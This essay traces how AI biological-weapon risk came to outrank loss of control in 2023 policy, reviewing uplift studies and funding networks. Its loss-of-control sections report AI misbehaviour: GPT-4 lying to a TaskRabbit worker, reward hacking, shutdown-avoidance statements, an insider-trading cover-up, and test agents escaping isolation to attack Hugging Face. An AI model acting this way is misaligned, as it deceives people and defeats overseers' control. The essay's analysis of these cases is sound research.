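The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, so nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as predicted or how hard they would have been to produce. The model was also a specialist tool used by experts. The experiment supports Matheny's concern that AI could help design new weapons, but it has little bearing on Amodei's concern about people who lack scientific skill.

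The first substantial account for chatbots came from a developer, OpenAI, in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), published with the model in March. Outside experts had tested early versions for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that GPT-4 could save an attacker time by finding obscure public information and explaining it to a non-expert, but that many answers were vague, impractical or wrong. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 would not be enough on its own to make a weapon. It suggested that the model might help attackers more than traditional search tools did, but published no measurement of the difference.

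The MIT classroom exercise attracted more attention. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how scientists produce them and pointed to weaknesses in DNA suppliers' checks. Some chatbots refused a few requests, but two groups got round the refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met none.

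No group used only a search engine, participants could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, and the researchers relied on what each group reported at the end, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that their work was a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. Their main conclusion went much further than a one-hour exercise could easily support, because they expected chatbots to make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

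Kevin Esvelt, who led that work, also contributed to a follow-up in October, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023). Participants used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one altered to remove its safeguards. The original usually refused malicious requests, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. This is good evidence that people can strip the safeguards from an openly released model. Like the earlier exercise, however, it had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show that the model made the information easier to obtain.

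### Anthropic's study and the trend behind the forecast

Anthropic had done the most extensive testing. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after Amodei's testimony, reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with a version of the company's model that lacked the monitoring applied to the public. In most areas the model rarely gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert level, but in some areas it often did. Larger models did better.

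The company published no questions, answers or scores, because it considered them too sensitive. Rocco Casagrande, whose consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, did red-teaming for Anthropic, gave more detail in December to Schumer's closed forum on loss of control. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) said his team had written several dozen questions covering the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the team asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once.

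Casagrande's team also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and found that the older versions did significantly worse. These results supported Amodei's forecast better than the trends in chips and algorithms he had presented to senators, because they measured improvement in the relevant knowledge. But they covered only about a year, and the trend may not continue for three years.

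Anthropic claimed that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, though it thought the effect was probably small at the time. The same post listed a comparison with a search engine as an important future experiment, so the claim rested on the judgement of people who had used the model. Casagrande conceded that the red-teaming did not show whether the model's knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether an attacker could have got it just as well from a search engine or library.

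RAND was the only one of these groups that had designed a proper comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), its October interim report, found that AI could produce worrying text about biological attacks, but left whether this would help an attacker to later research. Officials who met at Bletchley two weeks later therefore had RAND's method but not the results of its comparison.

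| Work | What the researchers did | Comparison with web search by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | Made a drug-discovery model look for toxic molecules | None |
| GPT-4 system card | Asked experts to test an early chatbot | A judgement, with no measurement |
| Soice and colleagues | Had non-scientists question chatbots for an hour | None |
| Gopal and colleagues | Compared an open model with and without safeguards | None |
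| Anthropic | Had experts question a model for over 150 hours | A judgement, with a measurement planned |
| Mouton and colleagues | Had teams plan attacks with and without a chatbot | Under way, with no results yet |

### The evidence on loss of control at the same date

Researchers had looked both for the ability to escape human control and for a tendency to act against a developer's wishes.

The main test of ability was also in the GPT-4 system card. Before the release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Amodei later mentioned to senators, test whether early versions could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The testers connected the model to a program that let it run code and work through a plan in steps, and judged it ineffective at all three tasks. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA.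 When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it lied and said it had poor eyesight. But the testers had set up much of the exercise themselves, and it fell far short of showing that the model could escape human control.

The Center's testers then ran a more systematic study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023), which gave four simple AI agents 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest ones. In both studies, the models might have done better with extra training or better software around them, so their failures did not prove that they could never succeed.

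The evidence on models' abilities looked similar for the two dangers. Models could do some, but not all, of what a biological attack or an escape would require.

The evidence on tendencies was older and easier to check. Amodei himself had described one of the best-known examples with Jack Clark, then a colleague at OpenAI, in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

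In that case the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed that a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

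The evidence from language models was less clear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that some models expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. But a model that writes this may only be imitating stories about robots. During the Bletchley summit, the testing organisation Apollo Research presented a simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure, illegally traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers had not told it to lie, but they had designed the scenario to elicit this behaviour.

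### Which case was stronger in 2023

The case for biological misuse relied on fewer unproven steps than the case for loss of control. A few people had already tried to use biological weapons, which showed that the intention existed. RAND's researchers later counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Success was rare, and a typical biological attack killed nobody. Nobody had yet shown that a chatbot would give such people help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

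Making the case for loss of control required showing that AI systems with enough access to do serious damage were both able and inclined to resist human control. The published examples of systems pursuing unintended goals, such as one steering a boat in a video game, were convincing. But concluding from them that an AI system might resist its owners required several assumptions about future technology.

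The evidence on loss of control had an important advantage because most of it was public. Anyone could rerun the coin experiment or argue about its meaning, while only Anthropic, its consultants and the officials they briefed had access to the most worrying biological findings. Those officials may have had good reasons for alarm, but readers of the published work could not check those reasons.

### The objection that nobody had a baseline

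The writer 1a3orn, who used a pseudonym, made the fullest contemporary criticism of the biological claims in *Propaganda or Science*. It followed the biological citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence of this kind:

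- A model must provide information that people can't easily get in other ways, such as from textbooks or the internet.
- A lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making the weapon.

1a3orn thought the citations failed both. Anthropic's statements were the best, but they relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. Its experts had spent 150 hours looking for dangerous knowledge in a chatbot, and 1a3orn asked whether they had also spent 150 hours looking for it online. 1a3orn took GPT-4's ability to modify harmful compounds that were already public as a sign that the model added little to what was already on the internet.

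The second test is harder to meet. If most of the difficulty lies in growing, handling and testing dangerous material, even a perfect explanation would help an attacker only a little. One commenter on the review, who had a degree in molecular biology, thought most barriers were practical and suggested that an attacker would do better to take an undergraduate microbiology course.

Others had already acknowledged that this comparison was missing. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explained how a chatbot might help someone misuse biology, for example by combining sources and raising points the user would not have thought to ask about. He suggested that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding that may have contributed to the failure of a Japanese cult's biological weapons programme. But he considered it an open question whether the chatbots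 of the time taught such subjects better than search engines. The UK government also acknowledged in October that this question was open.

The researchers who ran the Llama 2 exercise accepted that, without a comparison group using Google, it did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but they maintained that future models might. Other replies to *Propaganda or Science* similarly noted that the policy paper had explicitly not claimed that existing models were too risky. A commenter from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, added that some of the evidence was too dangerous to publish, but conceded that a secret example can also mislead the people who see it.

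1a3orn was right about the published evidence. The objection is strongest against a ban on open models, which would have had serious drawbacks and neither government imposed in 2023. It is much weaker against requiring developers to report test results, because a shortage of measurements is a reason to collect more.

### What RAND and OpenAI found in January 2024

RAND published its final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), less than three months after Bletchley. It described 12 teams of three people who played attackers in four imagined scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot called LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on it.

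Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises uneven plans, because good logistics are no use if the biology fails. A plan with scores of 3 and 3 gets 3.0, while one with scores of 5 and 1 gets only about 2.2.

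| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower for viability than those without. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023.

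That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. With so few teams, the researchers could have detected a difference of about one point but not a much smaller one. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, and one internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. LLM A also refused many questions, so the study partly measured how well its safeguards worked. RAND did not test a model without safeguards.

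Three extra teams showed how much a team's members affected its score. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans, although both had a chatbot. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest. But its members relied mainly on academic papers, and only four experts scored their plan, without the group discussion that lowered most other scores.

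Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's public claim that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, since the study covered only planning. Casagrande, whose company had worked on the study, had told senators at Schumer's forum in December that early results showed teams with a chatbot planning the operational side significantly better. The final report was less alarming. The operational advantage with LLM A was 0.88 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the teams with LLM B did slightly worse than those without a chatbot.

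OpenAI tested more people for a shorter time. According to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, an online post about the study, the company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, then set everyone tasks on different stages of making a biological threat. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

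OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 improved accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. The title of the online post went too far, because a small effect that might be due to chance is different from no effect.

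These studies answered the criticism about baselines, at least for the models of 2023. Chatbots gave attackers no large advantage in planning, though they may have given a small one. The results came too late to influence the 2023 documents, but they fit the cautious wording of the UK government's discussion paper better than they fit Sunak's speech about it.

### How the biological evidence changed by 2026

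The National Academies study that Biden had ordered came out in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It dealt mostly with specialised biological tools rather than chatbots, so it is most relevant to Matheny's worry about pathogens worse than those in nature. The committee found that such tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It thought suitable data was lacking, and noted that someone would still have to turn a computer design into a physical agent.

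Part of that finding soon needed updating. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. They started from a very small, well-understood virus that is harmless to people, so this was still far from designing a human pathogen.

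Chatbots improved faster. In early 2025 Anthropic ran a small trial in which its newest model helped novices somewhat in planning a weapon, but Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company's later models did better. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and made far fewer critical mistakes. On a separate test of solving problems in virology experiments, Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year.

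In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards to date because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions in July when it released ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind did the same. All three companies acted because their tests could not rule out the danger, which is a lower standard than showing that it existed.

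Planning a weapon is different from making one. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory study in which some participants had a chatbot and others had only the internet. It found no sign that the chatbot helped, but there were only eight participants and the tasks were basic. Everyone did surprisingly well, which led the company to suspect that hands-on skill might be a smaller barrier than many experts believed.

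A much larger trial challenged that suspicion. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either leading chatbots or only the internet. In summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with chatbots (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five).

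The difference is far too small to suggest that chatbots made people less successful, but the trial doesn't prove that they had no effect. People with chatbots did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. The clearest finding is that most novices failed with or without a chatbot. The trial is the best direct evidence on the danger that Amodei described, and its results are more reassuring than those of the trials on paper.

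The models in that trial are now more than a year old. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI continued to treat its new models as "High" in biology, its category for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the developers' own judgements, but neither company has an obvious commercial reason to tell customers that its product is more dangerous than it is.

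The concern has therefore shifted partly from novices to more capable attackers. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that AI agents may soon run specialised biological tools for their users and explain the results in plain language. Such a system could combine the instruction a chatbot provides with a biological design tool's capacity to generate new designs. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

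### What happened at Hugging Face

The most striking new evidence on loss of control came from a real break-in. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 for self-replication, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later.

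OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, so the loss of control was temporary, not the permanent kind that some experts fear. But the incident combined an unintended goal with the ability to act on it against a real target, which researchers had studied separately in 2023. There is no comparable public case of someone using a chatbot to carry out a large biological attack. In the public record as of late 2026, loss of control is better demonstrated than biological misuse, at least in a limited form.

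### Amodei's forecast after three years

Amodei had warned that between July 2025 and July 2026, AI systems might become able to fill in all the missing knowledge for a large biological attack unless safeguards were put in place.

The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that he was wrong. He was forecasting what models would be able to do, and terrorists rarely attempted biological attacks even before chatbots existed. Developers also added the safeguards that he had assumed might be missing, so the models most people used in 2025 were not a fair test of his forecast.

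He was right about the direction and roughly right about when developers would need to act. Chatbots gave no measurable advantage in RAND's planning study but a large one in Anthropic's trials less than two years later. Anthropic made both the forecast and the later decision to strengthen its safeguards, which is a reason for caution, but two competitors reached similar conclusions about their own models.

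It is less certain that models can fill in all the missing pieces. If those pieces include the skill to make an experiment work, the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models available at the start of the period could not give most novices that skill. If he meant only written knowledge, the trial can't show whether models could supply it, since a person may have perfect instructions and still fail in the lab. The trial also did not cover the stronger models released in the following year, or how much they would help a trained biologist.

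The condition about safeguards has also become harder to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that openly released models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap has held, by mid-2026 anyone could download a model roughly as capable as those that had worried the three companies a year earlier, and try to remove its safeguards. A laboratory trial in which both novices and trained biologists used such a model without its safeguards would test the forecast much more directly, but nobody appears to have published one.

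## Who carried the biological warning into government?

Anthropic, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the research organisation RAND all warned US officials about AI and biology in 2023. Gryphon and RAND also worked with the British government. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for much of the AI policy work in Washington, and the news site Politico published two investigations of its influence. Many of the same people and organisations also worked on the risk of losing control of AI, so their access to officials doesn't by itself explain why biology came first.

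### Briefings and a box of test tubes

In his written statement to the Senate, Amodei said Anthropic had recently briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes on its biology study, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He didn't name them. A day later Anthropic wrote that it was still briefing government and other laboratories, and that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" the White House commitments of 21 July. It didn't say whether it had also suggested putting biology first.

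Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon, which had tested models for Anthropic, also brought officials a more theatrical warning. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he entered the White House grounds with a small black box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, who had led the MIT classroom exercise, filled the tubes and a colleague took them to the meeting.

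Published accounts differ on which chatbot was involved and when the demonstration took place. In April 2026, the New York Times named ChatGPT and placed the demonstration "nearly three years ago", which suggests mid-2023. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) names Anthropic's Claude and dates the demonstration to early 2023. The earlier date would put it before Biden and Harris met the heads of the AI companies in May, but the later date might not.

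The box showed that a chatbot could list the ingredients and that a scientist could obtain them, but not that a novice could assemble them or that Esvelt, a genetic engineer, had needed a chatbot to write the list. Still, it gave officials who saw it a vivid reason to worry about DNA suppliers, which the executive order later covered in detail.

### The officials who received the warning

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the administration's work on AI, and Ben Buchanan was its special adviser on AI. Buchanan came from CSET, at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later became RAND's president, recruited him while working at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper obtained the hiring records under the Freedom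 of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner connects him mainly with limits on chip exports to China. Its account of the records shows how he was hired but does not suggest that he pressed for action on biological weapons.

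The White House also had biosecurity staff, as many as 30 by the end of Biden's term, according to three former officials in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had founded a steering committee on pandemic preparedness with members of both chambers of Congress. Inglesby told senators in November 2023 that the committee had held more than 20 sessions. A warning about AI and pathogens therefore reached some officials and congressional staff who already knew the subject.

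### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give high priority to threats to human survival.

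The fellowships ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who organised the AI forums with Schumer. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The fellow may have influenced Blumenthal, who took up biological misuse and loss of control more than any other senator at the July hearing. But Politico did not report when the fellow arrived. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with his plan to license AI developers, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

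Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

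Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on laws that might benefit their funder's associates. Federal law allowed the arrangement, and other organisations also paid for fellows. Outside funding for government staff already had a precedent in AI policy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff at the White House science office.

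Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, so Fortune's (2023) claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence is too strong for the fellowships. Still, a senator meeting a fellow might not have known who ultimately paid the fellow's salary.

### Open Philanthropy's money

Politico reported these grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
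| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety, according to the funder |
| CSET | $97 million in two grants | 2019 and 2021 | Founding and running the centre |
| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Salaries |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Not given |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |

Only one of these grants was specifically for biosecurity. The total for RAND is uncertain, because Open Philanthropy lists a $10.5 million gift to RAND on its website that may be the May grant under another description, or additional money. Open Philanthropy made the gift after the April grant and filed it under risks from AI. Matheny could spend it as he chose, and he put it towards policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre and a research fund.

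Open Philanthropy also had personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the $10.5 million gift, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021, and Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee it in September 2023. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to give any profits to his philanthropic work. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

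### RAND's part in the executive order

Politico published its second investigation, by Brendan Bordelon, in December 2023. Its summary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the order's reporting requirements. According to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon had an audio recording of an internal meeting at which some RAND employees voiced concern about RAND's AI work. Matheny had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

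Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, cited Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the order's biological measures and its reporting rules. Cruz was a hostile source who also accused the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans, which his evidence about RAND doesn't support.

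RAND did not deny the work. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that its job was to do research and share it with policymakers. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. An unnamed AI researcher objected to this, telling Politico, in remarks repeated by Liberty Nation, that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing provisions instead of helping officials to draft their own. Hiday had told Politico in October that strict rules stopped any funder from influencing RAND's conclusions.

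Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Readers can check this claim against Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

| Alstott's proposal | Nearest measure in the order |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Reports on clusters, and identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
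| Require security for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on security above the same threshold |
| Have independent assessors review frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Reports on the developer's own test results, with no power to block a release |
| Create a legally protected way for companies and government to share safety problems | Reports to the government only |
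| Check the customers of DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | A screening framework, enforced through research funding |
| Screen genetic material above a length such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length set in the order |

Cruz was right that the subjects overlap, and the shared figure of 10^26 is hard to explain as coincidence. But Biden turned several of Alstott's proposed requirements into reporting duties and dropped the idea of holding back unsafe models. DNA screening was also an old proposal that officials could have found elsewhere. Alstott did not suggest the order's separate threshold for biological models.

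Alstott made a stronger claim about biology than Amodei had. He told senators that existing models could help non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, including in carrying them out. He cited no study. RAND's own interim report, a month later, left open whether chatbots gave attackers any real help. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

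Alstott had also lobbied in private. On 19 April he emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

### The British Taskforce

In Britain the warning reached government mainly through the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. He was already concerned about control of AI when he took the job in June, having warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board.

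The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers in its first progress report, in September. Its second report, published on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), brought the number of partner organisations to 11. The table sorts them by main field, which in a few cases is a matter of judgement.

| Field | Advisers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security | None |
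| Biosecurity | None | Gryphon Scientific; RAND, which also works on AI and national security more widely |
| AI research, including alignment and loss of control | Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety |
| Cybersecurity | None | Trail of Bits |
| Other or general | Matt Clifford, technology investor; Helen Stokes-Lampard, doctor | Advai, Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, OpenMined |

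Politico had claimed that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The list only partly supports this, since the largest group of advisers came from national security. It does show that biosecurity specialists were few, as none of the seven advisers was one. Christiano was a leading alignment researcher, and Bengio had stressed to the US Senate the risk of losing control of AI.

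The Taskforce's hiring followed a similar pattern. The department had one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June, and he announced recruits with experience at organisations including Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger, who led a group at Cambridge working partly on alignment, helped plan the research.

Even so, Hogarth opened both reports with examples of misuse. He wrote that AI that is better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that AI that is better at modelling biology could increase biological ones. He gave no comparable example of a system escaping control. For the summit, his team prepared demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

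### How far the network explains the priority

The US executive order gave biology a section and loss of control only a phrase. If this network had simply passed its own priorities to officials, loss of control should have done at least as well. Open Philanthropy had long focused on the threat AI itself might pose to human survival, and its grant to the Center for AI Safety came months before that group's statement on extinction. Alstott listed bioweapons and "progressively more general intelligence" in the same sentence. Anthropic expected its methods for testing biological risks to help later with dangers such as deception. Most of the critics Politico quoted complained about talk of machines taking over and hardly mentioned pathogens.

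The network's members may have presented biology first because officials found it easier to accept. If so, the network's influence would be part of the explanation. But its members' judgement can't be the full explanation, because British officials heard from many of the same groups and gave loss of control much more attention.

Casagrande's firm, Gryphon, tested Anthropic's models, contributed to RAND's study, briefed the White House and worked with the British Taskforce. Casagrande says it began working with AI developers in February 2023. An official who heard the same warning from Anthropic, Gryphon and RAND might have taken them for three independent opinions, but all three drew partly on the same small group of experts.

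### Did the laboratories want rules that would hurt their rivals?

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the leading ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." Others thought talk of catastrophe conveniently drew attention away from privacy, bias and copyright, where new rules could cost the companies money immediately.

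The sharpest conflict was over openly released models. According to an internal Google memo quoted by DailyAI, open-source developers had been "quietly eating our lunch". A rule against releasing model weights, justified by biological danger, would have removed some of that competition.

On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

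Scrutiny is a good remedy for biased answers or faulty code, because developers can fix the problems outsiders find. It is less effective against a model that helps with weapons, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But openness lets independent researchers test claims about biological risk, which they could not do with Anthropic's unpublished results. Supporters of open models also had interests of their own. Meta was giving away its Llama models, and Schreckinger reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz worried about anything that might slow AI down.

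The laboratories' stated reason, which Amodei had given senators, was that safeguards on their own models would achieve little if attackers could use someone else's. But he proposed compulsory safety tests for "all models", which could have been a heavy burden for a small company, so the critics had a real proposal to object to.

But the companies lobbied for different policies. Altman had asked for licences, but in June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Time reported the same month that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, including rules that would have affected OpenAI's own models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, partly to prevent mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and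 then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and leave smaller developers free of them. That was broadly true of Biden's executive order, whose general threshold was above virtually every model in use. For open models, the order asked only for a study of the risks and benefits of releasing weights. A threshold can still favour large companies later, when smaller rivals reach it and have fewer lawyers and testers to meet the same requirements.

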